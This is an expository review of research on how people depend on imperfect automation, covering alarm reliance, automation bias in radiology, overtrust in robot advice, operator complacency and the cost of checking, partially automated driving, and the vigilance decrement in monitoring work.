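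Researchers who study alarms distinguish two ways of depending on a machine. Reliance is taking the alarm's silence to mean that all is well and attending to other work, and compliance is dropping other work to respond as soon as the alarm sounds. The distinction comes from a model by Meyer, which predicts that a machine's misses will reduce reliance and its false alarms will reduce compliance.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this with eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, inspected targets through its camera and watched a set of gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm for the gauges, and another had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right about 60% of the time. One of these alarms erred mostly by sounding when nothing had failed, the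 other mostly by missing failures, and the pilots knew which kind they had.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges, in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time to first look at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

(The first look is timed from the alarm, or from the failure itself in the group without one.)

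The perfect alarm more than halved the time pilots spent looking at the gauges, which shows they relied on it. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm checked the gauges more than pilots with no alarm, but looked at them immediately when it sounded. Pilots whose alarm often sounded falsely were almost as slow to look as pilots without one, and then spent several more seconds making sure the failure was real. Both imperfect alarms left busy pilots worse at finding failures than having no alarm, although each group had only about ten pilots.

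The pilots with many false alarms also looked at the gauges twice as much when the alarm was silent as those with the perfect alarm, which Meyer's model doesn't predict. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley followed this up with a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). They had 32 students keep a drifting ball in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 80 half-minute trials, the gauge went out of range 40 times. One version of the aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while another raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

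The students could always safely trust the first version's silence, but they still steered worse during it than students with a perfect aid, evidently because they kept glancing at the gauge. False alarms had reduced their trust in the aid's silence as well as in its alarms, so reliance and compliance are not independent. The students accepted 35% of the false alarms, and their d′ was 2.04, compared with 2.61 for students with the miss-prone aid and 3.03 for students with no aid.

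With the miss-prone version, the students caught 95% of the failures that the aid had missed. They knew that it tended to miss failures, so they watched the gauge, which was out of range on 32 of the 72 trials (44%) when the aid was silent. People do check when a machine's silence is unreliable. The difficulty is that a good detector's silence is nearly always right, with perhaps one target in 892 images.

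A machine with many false alarms would therefore keep people alert to its misses, and there is some support for this from driving. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator study in which people who ignored a warning system with many false alarms suffered less when it missed a hazard, but also benefited less from its correct warnings. It is not settled why misses and false alarms affect people differently. An operator has to deal with the noise of a false alarm but may not notice a miss. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the cause is this difference in conspicuousness or a difference in trust.

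### Ten readers and fourteen missed cancers

In an eye-tracking study at the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, Taib and colleagues directly measured the harm of omissions. Ten readers from the English breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammogram cases without help. Six weeks later they read the same cases with commercial software, which outlined any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

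The researchers deliberately made nearly half of the 60 cases ones the software had got wrong, with 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something. The other 32 were 26 cancers it had marked and 6 healthy cases it had correctly left unmarked, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% (10 cancers) without the software to 39% (5 or 6) with it. The readers were experienced, had the images in front of them, and had been able to find most of these cancers six weeks earlier.

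On the 14 healthy cases with false marks, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. In one normal mammogram with three false marks, six of the ten readers picked out a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with the marks in view.

With the software, the readers became less ready to call anyone back, whether the woman had a cancer that the software had missed or a healthy breast that it had marked. Readers who simply followed the marks would have called back more of the healthy women. If one treats the medians as a single reader's results, the criterion moved from about −0.7 to 0, while d′ fell by about 0.3 from a value already slightly below zero, because on these awkward cases the healthy breasts looked more suspicious than the cancers. Most of the change therefore looks like a shift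 in criterion, similar to the one that the ideal analyst would make on an unmarked pile. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes the same combination. With AI support, the hit rate fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28% and reading time dropped by 38%.

The reason the readers became more reluctant on marked cases is less clear. Low scores may have reassured them, as the marks in the example above scored only 35, 35 and 10. They may have trusted the software to catch the real cancers and so stopped acting on their own weaker suspicions. Or, because everyone read without the software first, they may have been stricter the second time for reasons unrelated to it. A control group that read twice without the software would have settled this last point.

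Readers' gaze changed slightly with the software. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second with the software and 0.47 without. On the falsely marked healthy cases, fixations were shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false marks, as does the passage Hall quotes from the paper, which describes a "more superficial review" of these marks. Correct marks did not change readers' gaze.

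Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers searched less and so missed cancers. The drop is consistent with that, but it amounts to less than one fixation per case over a 25-second reading. That alone seems unlikely to have made the median reader miss four or five cancers out of 14. Readers may have looked in the wrong places, which an average rate would not reveal, or they may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the software hadn't marked them. The second possibility would better fit the shift in criterion.

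The study's cases were very unlike those in a screening clinic. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60, and if the missed cancers carried no marks elsewhere, 14 of the 20 unmarked cases were cancers. A reader who had known this would have searched the unmarked cases hardest. The readers evidently treated them as safe, perhaps because nearly all cases in their daily work are free of cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes the result as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect because it comes from one small study with a set enriched for errors. The study also tested one vendor's software on readers with little experience of such tools. The size of the drop in ordinary screening is unknown, but the study is strong evidence that experienced readers can lose a large part of their ability to find a cancer when the software has missed it.

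### Wrong labels

A mark directs attention to a place, while a label gives a conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram was labelled with a category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the categories themselves. The first ten were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

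| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

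These figures compare the radiologists' performance with correct and wrong advice, but don't show how they would have done without any. Some of the gap may therefore be due to correct categories helping them rather than wrong ones hurting them. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the test were wrong, far more than one would expect from software in clinical use. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not estimate how often it misleads them in practice.

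In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans with and without AI marks. On cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

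Experienced readers dismissed false marks on brain scans and, in Nottingham, on mammograms, but wrong BI-RADS categories misled them more than half the time. One possible reason is that a mark points to a spot where an expert can look and see that nothing is wrong. A category covers the whole image, and the only way to check it is to redo the rating. Sánchez offers a similar explanation, as an untested hypothesis, for why AI helps doctors more with marks on images than with written diagnoses. The same reasoning would also explain why experience did not protect the Nottingham readers when the machine left a cancer unmarked, since without a mark even an expert has no particular spot to check.

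Machines are not the only cause of this. In an experiment Sánchez cites, physicians given the same incorrect advice did about equally badly whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Labels can also change people's confidence without changing their judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The paper describes this as possible "passive reassurance".

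### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested advice from a robot that had no competence at the task. Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. The robot gave an opinion that agreed with the participant half the time, regardless of the truth. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

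| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer and felt more confident. When it disagreed, most people switched, and in the second experiment they were less accurate than chance. Whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen made no difference in the first experiment, and a humanlike manner made only a small difference in the second. People changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements even with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

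Switching to the robot's answer made sense given what participants believed. When two observers disagree about a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, it is best to go with the more accurate one, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Those who switched had also been less confident initially (about 49%) than those who did not switch (about 66%).

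The belief was wrong, but participants had little way to discover this. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and they could learn little from how often the robot disagreed with them. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a 72%-accurate person on about 4 of the 12 trials. This one disagreed on 6, a difference few people would notice.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military target identification and that their participants were not soldiers. The task also relied on memory, since the symbol was gone by the time the robot spoke. It is therefore a better model of a filtered or merged display, where the operator gets the machine's conclusion but no longer has the data behind it, than of a box on a sonar image, which the analyst can inspect for as long as necessary.

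### Things that nobody asked the machine to find

A machine can miss the kind of target it was built to find, as in the cases above, and it will also leave unmarked anything it wasn't instructed to look for. A mine detector doesn't mark a leaking pipeline, for example, so an operator is mistaken to read its empty screen as "nothing of interest here." General-purpose AI models, which can describe almost anything in an image or a report, might do better.

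Shin (2026) tested this in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* with 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule (a small growth) and something life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When Shin asked four language models to report all significant findings, they mentioned the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the other finding.

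The models usually did the task they were given, completing the nodule assessment in 91% of cases under the work-up instruction. Bigger models weren't reliably better, and neither was a model that reasons before it answers. In a further test of three flagship models, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever did. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, and still did so when Shin explicitly forbade it.

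The same thing happened with images. Shin pasted a small star or a faint disc onto chest pictures and asked four models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always mentioned it when he asked for a description of everything in the picture.

Shin accepts the objection that these models were only following instructions, but replies that people who miss things in attention experiments are following instructions too. For an operator, blame matters less than what a clean report means. Unlike the person who wrote the instruction, a doctor who reads the result may not know that the instruction covered only nodules.

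The test was easier than real radiology in one respect, because the dangerous finding was already in the text and the models didn't have to detect it. Shin built the descriptions from templates, and other language models judged the answers. He ran the tests in June 2026, and the wide differences between models suggest that newer ones could behave differently. Still, his narrow instruction is an ordinary request that a hospital might well build into its software.

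A second model can catch such omissions. Shin had one read each narrow report alongside the original description and look for anything critical the report had left out. It caught the dangerous finding in all 24 test cases that contained one, and raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases without one.

A human reader is a less reliable safeguard when considering the same narrow question as the machine. Shin cites a study in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. In another study, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists asked to rule out melanoma missed the signs of iron poisoning in the eye.

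## How often people check the raw data behind a reliable machine

The Nottingham radiologists had every mammogram in front of them, but many operators have to leave another task to look at the raw data, which is on a different screen from the machine's verdict or behind a click. Complacency is checking a machine's work less often than a stated standard requires. Researchers mostly use the word without the everyday suggestion of smugness, to describe an operator who can't watch several jobs at once and who, as the shift goes on, looks less often at the job a machine already does.

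### Three jobs on one screen

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the idea its first experimental support. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while software watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch them.

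For some people, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the software, people in the constant condition were substantially worse at catching its failures than people in the alternating condition.

Average reliability can't explain this, because the alternating software's average fell between those of the constantly poor and constantly good software. People seem to learn how much to check the raw data behind a machine whose reliability stays constant, and then stop adjusting. When reliability changes every ten minutes, they have a reason to keep checking.

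When the experimenters had people do only the monitoring task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the software's reliability. So the failures were easy enough to see. People missed them when they also had a tracking task and a fuel task to do, much as the drone pilots looked less at their gauges when they had a perfect alarm.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model built from simple connected units that learn from experience. The model reproduces the basic decline in monitoring, the benefit of varying reliability and the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator. Because the model has no attitudes, it shows that ordinary learning would be enough to produce this pattern, though it doesn't prove that people learn in the same way.

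### Air traffic controllers

The volunteers in the 1993 study had little stake in the outcome, which left open whether professionals would do better. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose more of their own routes and share decisions with controllers. A decision aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were on course to come too close to each other.

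When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. When it failed to warn of a conflict, they were less likely to notice the conflict than when they had no aid, even though the raw data was on the radar display the whole time. Eye tracking linked the misses to fewer looks at that display, as one would expect if the controllers had shifted their attention to other work.

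The comparison depends on a single missed warning because only the first failure catches people who have no reason to expect one. Each controller therefore gets only one chance to succeed or fail, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The direction of the effect agrees with what the student pilots and the volunteers did.

### Complacency as a division of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and proposed that complacency and automation bias both depend on attention. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Operators who show automation bias by following a wrong recommendation have often failed to look at the evidence against it, or have looked without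 taking it in.

When an operator skips a check and the machine turns out to have been right, nothing bad happens, and the saved time goes into a task where effort has a visible effect, such as steering or managing fuel. This makes the next skipped check a little easier to justify. Because the operator didn't look, any small errors the machine did make also go unnoticed, so the operator's opinion of the machine can improve even on days when it does badly.

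This loop explains why practice doesn't help. People who practice with a machine that nearly always works learn not to check it. The loop also gives some reason to expect experts to be affected, since they have usually spent the most hours with the machine and have the most other work to do. A controller's expertise also can't help with a radar display they haven't looked at.

One objection is that checking the raw data less often may be the correct decision when the machine is usually right and the operator has other things to do. In that case, it may be unfair to call the behavior "complacency."

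### When a check pays

Suppose an operator is deciding whether to look at the raw data behind something that the machine has passed as clear. Let q be the chance that the machine left a target behind, h the chance that the operator finds it by looking, C the cost of missing it and k the cost of the check. Looking saves q × h × C on average, so it pays when

q × h × C > k.

The threshold for C is therefore k / (q × h). With the earlier detector that marks 90% of targets, one unmarked image in 892 contains a target. Suppose the operator finds 70% of these targets, about the share of missed cancers that the Nottingham readers found when working unaided. Checking is then worthwhile only if C is more than about 1,270 times k. The table repeats this calculation for detectors with different hit rates, all of which wrongly mark 10% of the empty images. The last column assumes that each check takes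 half a minute.

| Pile of images | Chance of a target (q) | A miss must cost more than | In the analyst's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, detector finds 90% | 1 in 12 | 17 checks | 9 minutes |
| Unmarked, detector finds 60% | 1 in 224 | 320 checks | 2.7 hours |
| Unmarked, detector finds 90% | 1 in 892 | 1,270 checks | 10.6 hours |
| Unmarked, detector finds 99% | 1 in 8,911 | 12,700 checks | 106 hours |

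A factory shouldn't pay someone for 10 hours of work to find one more scratched bottle, so its inspector is right to ignore the bottles the machine has passed. A missed mine does far more harm, so a navy should want the unmarked seabed checked even at the bottom of the table. A miss at a screening clinic is also serious, but there the cost k includes the worry and extra tests that follow from false alarms.

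How often analysts check unmarked images depends as much on the time available as on how serious a miss would be. In the example, an analyst would need 74 hours to go through all 8,920 unmarked images and would find about seven targets. If the ship sails in 20 hours, the analyst should first spend 9 hours on the 1,080 marked images, which are each about 74 times as likely to contain a target. In the remaining 11 hours, the analyst can check 1,320 unmarked images and will find about one more target. About 7,600 images stay unopened because the navy assigned too few analysts to check them all in time.

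This is also why the second task mattered so much in the 1993 study. Here k is what the operator loses on other tasks by glancing at the gauges. With nothing else to do, k is close to zero and it makes sense to look all the time, which is what people did. When the operator also has to steer an aircraft, every glance takes attention away from steering.

### Where the sum goes wrong

Operators rarely know the miss rate, q. An operator who opens 300 unmarked images and finds nothing can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a miss rate above about 1 in 100. Roughly, after n checks without a find, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Confirming a rate as low as 1 in 892 would take nearly 2,700 checks without a find, or 22 hours of work. The people in the tracking experiments who stopped checking after a few trials happened to be right about their algorithm, but they had seen too few trials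 to know that.

The value of h can also fall as trust in the machine grows. It fell to 39% for the Nottingham readers when they had the software's marks on screen. At that rate, the threshold in the third row of the table rises from 1,270 checks to nearly 2,300. A halfhearted check is less useful, so operators have less reason to make one. They can go from careful checks to token ones to none while making a defensible choice at each step.

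The operator bears k, the burden of checking, but often not C, the harm from a miss. Most of that harm falls on someone in a car, on a ship or in a waiting room. An inspector who checks everything goes home late and misses a quota every day, while most inspectors who check nothing will never learn of a target they missed. The same level of checking can therefore be sensible for the operator and much too low for everyone else. This seems to be the strongest reason to keep the concept of complacency, since it lets us distinguish how often operators find checking worthwhile from how often the people who depend on them need it.

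### Watching something that changes

A still image needs one decision, to check or not. A radar display or a set of gauges needs a decision about how often to look, and the best interval follows from a similar sum. Suppose the machine lets a fault through r times a minute on average, each minute that the fault goes unnoticed costs c, and each look costs k. An operator who looks every T minutes spends k/T a minute on looking. On average a fault begins halfway between two looks and lasts for T/2 minutes, which costs r × c × T/2 a minute. The total is lowest when

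T = √(2k / (r × c)).

Suppose that looking at the raw data takes five seconds away from other work, that each minute a fault goes unnoticed adds ten minutes of repair work, and that the machine lets one fault through every ten hours. The best interval between looks is about three minutes. If the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, letting through one fault every thousand hours, the best interval is about ten times longer, or half an hour.

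The total cost also falls tenfold, so the improvement is real. But each remaining fault now runs for an average of 16 minutes before anyone sees it, up from a minute and a half. An investigator who examined one of these faults afterwards would find that the operator hadn't looked at the display for a long time, and would probably call that complacent, even though the operator had checked at exactly the calculated best rate.

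The formula assumes that a fault persists until someone finds it, but many don't. If faults are visible for only ten seconds before they do damage, an operator who checks every minute will miss most of them. The only useful choices are to check at least every ten seconds or to stop checking. The machine's reliability then hardly affects how often to check, until faults become so rare that checking isn't worth the effort.

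### Judging operators against a standard

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). They thought this undesirable because the design of the system may be at fault. A missed signal alone doesn't prove complacency, since even an operator who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a signal appears. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would look and then show that the real one looked less often. Looking more often than the ideal is also a mistake, because it takes time from other work.

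The 1993 result is incomplete by this test. People whose software had constant reliability caught fewer failures, but detection scores can't show whether they checked the raw data too rarely or checked it at a sensible rate and were unlucky.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task, assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculated which had the lowest. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. One would expect this if the faults in the simulation were brief and still common enough to be worth catching.

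Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to previously published data. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they should have, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made them less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that it didn't account for the poor monitoring.

Their argument casts more doubt on a gradual slide into neglect than on the safety concern. The people with the reliable machine still fell short of the ideal, whatever the reason. How efficient their eye movements look also depends on the values the modellers chose, and a heavier penalty for missed faults could make the same movements look less efficient.

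Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin uses a standard for checking that doesn't require knowing any costs. In their simulated process plant, an aid raises an alarm when something fails and names the likely fault. Operators meet the standard if they open every reading needed to confirm or refute that diagnosis. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate such a plant alongside other tasks. During training, some experienced alarms that failed to sound, while the others were only told that this might happen.

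People who had experienced the failures were less complacent about the alarms afterwards, and missed fewer faults when an alarm failed. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and no less likely to accept a wrong one. In the formula, they had raised their estimate of q for a silent alarm but not for a diagnosis. This was reasonable, because no diagnosis had been wrong in their experience. Someone may check one function of a system closely and trust another, so complacency isn't a general trait of a person, or even of a person's dealings with one machine. Training with failures will probably help only with the kind of failure it includes.

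The Berlin standard is strict because it treats anything short of a full check as too little, even for a person with three other tasks. Moray and Inagaki's ideal operator might skip some of those readings. An operator can also open every reading and still accept a false diagnosis, by explaining away the reading that contradicts it or by looking at that reading without taking it in. The number of readings opened is therefore a fairly good measure of effort but a weaker measure of protection against error.

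### Drivers whose car watches the road

This problem now also occurs outside the laboratory, in partly automated cars. In a car with what the Society of Automotive Engineers calls level 2 automation, the system steers and controls the speed in certain conditions, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The raw data is the view through the windscreen, so the driver can check it with one eye movement.

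*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reports that drivers who steer by hand need to look at the road and correct their course at least every 3 seconds. When the car steers, they no longer need to make these corrections, but they still need to notice the occasional hazard that the car has missed, and such a hazard may leave them only a few seconds to react. They therefore have to look about as often as before, but without any lane drift to prompt them.

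Early evidence suggested that drivers would use the attention automation frees for other tasks. De Winter and colleagues pooled 12 studies in which people worked through small tasks on a screen in the car. Drivers completed 112% as many tasks with adaptive cruise control, which manages only the distance to the car in front, as in manual driving, and 261% as many with systems that also steered. But the same review found that drivers of automated cars could notice more of their surroundings than manual drivers if someone asked them to or gave them a reason.

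Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, updated the evidence on level 2 systems to May 2024. They combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, that compared partial automation with manual driving in a total of 1,482 participants. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, counting 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

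| With partial automation, compared with manual driving | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from what matters for driving, overall | 0.51 more | Yes |
| Looking at the instrument panel | 0.66 more | Yes |
| Looking at other things off the road | 0.40 more | Yes |
| Looking at the road and mirrors | 0.62 less | Yes |
| Side tasks, in simulators | 0.76 more | Yes |
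| Side tasks, on real roads | 0.11 more | No |
| Mental workload | 0.04 less | No |

The result for glances is the most solid. It showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results over dull ones, and it did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads. Some of the extra looking at the instrument panel may be useful, since that is where many cars show whether the system is on. But drivers also looked more at things that had nothing to do with the car, and less at the road.

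The evidence on side tasks is much weaker. The large effect in simulators comes from only three samples, and there were signs of publication bias. The seven samples from real roads showed no clear difference. People may well be more willing to pick up a phone in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt anyone.

Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in workload between driving with the system on and with it off. This is surprising because the car does the steering, and older reviews based on drivers' own ratings had found a lower workload. Reaction times to a simple signal, the usual behavioural measure, even suggested a slightly higher workload with the system on. One explanation is that supervising a machine is also work. Another is that drivers reacted slowly because they had too little to do, and Biondi has argued elsewhere that the reaction test can't distinguish this from having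 too much to do.

Averages can hide long glances away from the road, which matter most. The US road safety agency NHTSA's guidelines treat a task as distracting when single glances away from the road last longer than 2 seconds and the total exceeds 12. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 56 metres in 2 seconds. Gaspar and Carney's 2019 study, which Vasta and Biondi include, followed ten drivers on real roads for five days. It found no difference in the average total time with eyes off the road, but the longest totals came with the system on. Noble and colleagues recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the system on, the average glance away from the road was no longer, but drivers looked away more often and their longest single glance was longer.

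Drivers also seem to change with experience. In Stapel and colleagues' road study, only drivers who were used to the system said that it lowered their workload. Naujoks and colleagues found no overall effect on side tasks, but experienced users did more of them with the system on. Reagan and colleagues followed ten drivers for four weeks and found that they handled their phones more with the system on in the second part of a drive, but not in the first. These groups are small, and results can differ between samples. Dunn and colleagues found that drivers looked away more under automation in a group of 30, but found no difference in a group of 120. Still, most of the differences are in the direction we would expect if drivers become more likely to skip checks each time they skip one without consequences.

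The most recent road studies in the review have similar findings about where drivers look but different findings about how mentally engaged they are. Biondi and Jajo (2024) had 30 people, mostly in their early twenties, drive for 80 minutes. With the system on, they spent more total time looking away from the road and looked at the touchscreen for longer at a time, but they reacted to the test signal just as fast. Figalová and colleagues (2024) played 30 drivers a series of identical tones with an occasional odd one. The drivers' brain response to the odd tone was weaker with the system on, though they rated their workload the same. The researchers interpreted the weaker response as a sign that the drivers had less attention left over for sounds from outside the task.

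An experimenter sat in the car in most of the road studies, and a driver with a researcher in the next seat probably looks at the road more than a driver alone. Whether drivers choose when to use the system also matters. Cooper and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive for six to eight weeks, partly under instructions to use one mode or the other and partly as they liked. In both modes, the drivers did fewer side tasks when they made the choice than when the researchers made it for them. Experiments that impose automation for a whole drive may therefore overstate how much drivers neglect the road when they can switch the system off.

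## Boredom, fatigue and wandering attention in monitoring work

Drivers who stop watching the road have usually found something else to look at, but many operators have nothing else to do. A guard watching quiet camera screens, or a sonar analyst late in a shift, may have only one job and fully intend to do it well. In the 1993 flight simulation, people who only monitored caught the failures easily, but they worked in half-hour sessions and failures were fairly frequent. When watches are longer and signals rarer, people get worse at detecting the signals over time, an effect researchers call the vigilance decrement.

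The psychologist Norman Mackworth first measured how attention declines during monitoring work in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force asked for help with radar operators who missed echoes. In his clock test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small jumps, about one a second. People watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump, which happened roughly 12 times every half hour. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that.

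*The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or news of how well people were doing reduced or removed the decline in performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers have since found the same decline in real occupations. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security cameras and airport baggage screening.

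### What gets worse during a watch

A falling hit rate has at least three possible causes. Sensitivity (d′) may drop, the criterion may rise, or operators may have lapses, periods when they look away or take nothing in. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the hit rate alone cannot separate a loss of sensitivity from a change of criterion, although much of the research has relied on it.

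Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people miss more signals as a watch goes on. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity (d′). Parasuraman later sorted the existing experiments by type of task. He found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, as when listening for a tone slightly louder than usual. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71.

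Some of that loss may come from the way researchers calculate d′. People on a long watch raise very few false alarms. If they become more reluctant to report anything, their hit rate and false-alarm rate should both fall, but a false-alarm rate near zero can't fall much further. Suppose the hit rate drops from 84% to 69% while the measured false-alarm rate stays the same. The calculated d′ would then fall by 0.5, even if only the criterion had changed.

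Thomson and colleagues tested this objection by having people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, the stream also included names of animals without four legs, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers analysed only the responses to targets and these similar words, the criterion still rose during the task, but sensitivity no longer fell.

Lapses can also distort the formula's results. Suppose an operator finds 80% of signals and raises false alarms on 5% of other events, which gives a d′ of 2.5. Later in the watch, the operator lapses a quarter of the time and performs as before the rest of the time. The hit rate falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 3.75%, so d′ appears to fall to 2.0 and the criterion appears to rise from 0.4 to about 0.8, although neither has changed while the operator is paying attention.

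McCarley and Yamani varied signal strength to separate the three causes. Lapses make people miss even very obvious signals, whereas a loss of sensitivity mostly affects fainter ones. They found evidence for all three, but other researchers who applied the same method to a larger data set found lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the reported loss is an artefact, but think it would be wrong to dismiss all of it.

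A higher criterion may partly be a sensible adjustment. Craig reviewed 30 published studies and found that people tend to expect too many signals at first. They report too many, then come down towards the true number as they learn how rare signals are. The ideal analyst in the earlier example raised the criterion on unmarked images for the same reason. An operator who has done the job for years has presumably already made this adjustment, and may start each watch with the low hit rate that a laboratory volunteer reaches after an hour.

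### Too much work or too little

One family of theories holds that monitoring wears people out. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue that monitoring is hard work because the operator has to decide about one event after another without a rest, which uses up mental resources faster than they can recover. Researchers had usually thought of it as an easy task that lowered people's arousal, or general alertness.

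Warm and colleagues attribute failures in monitoring to a loss of mental resources, not to low arousal, as do Grier et al. (2003). People describe watches as demanding, and they become more distressed and less engaged during them, more so when the task is harder. Ultrasound measurements also show changes in brain blood flow that accompany the decline in performance, which Warm and colleagues regard as independent support. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites experiments in which performance fell further when the task was more demanding, and *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which it fell further when people also had to hold locations in memory.

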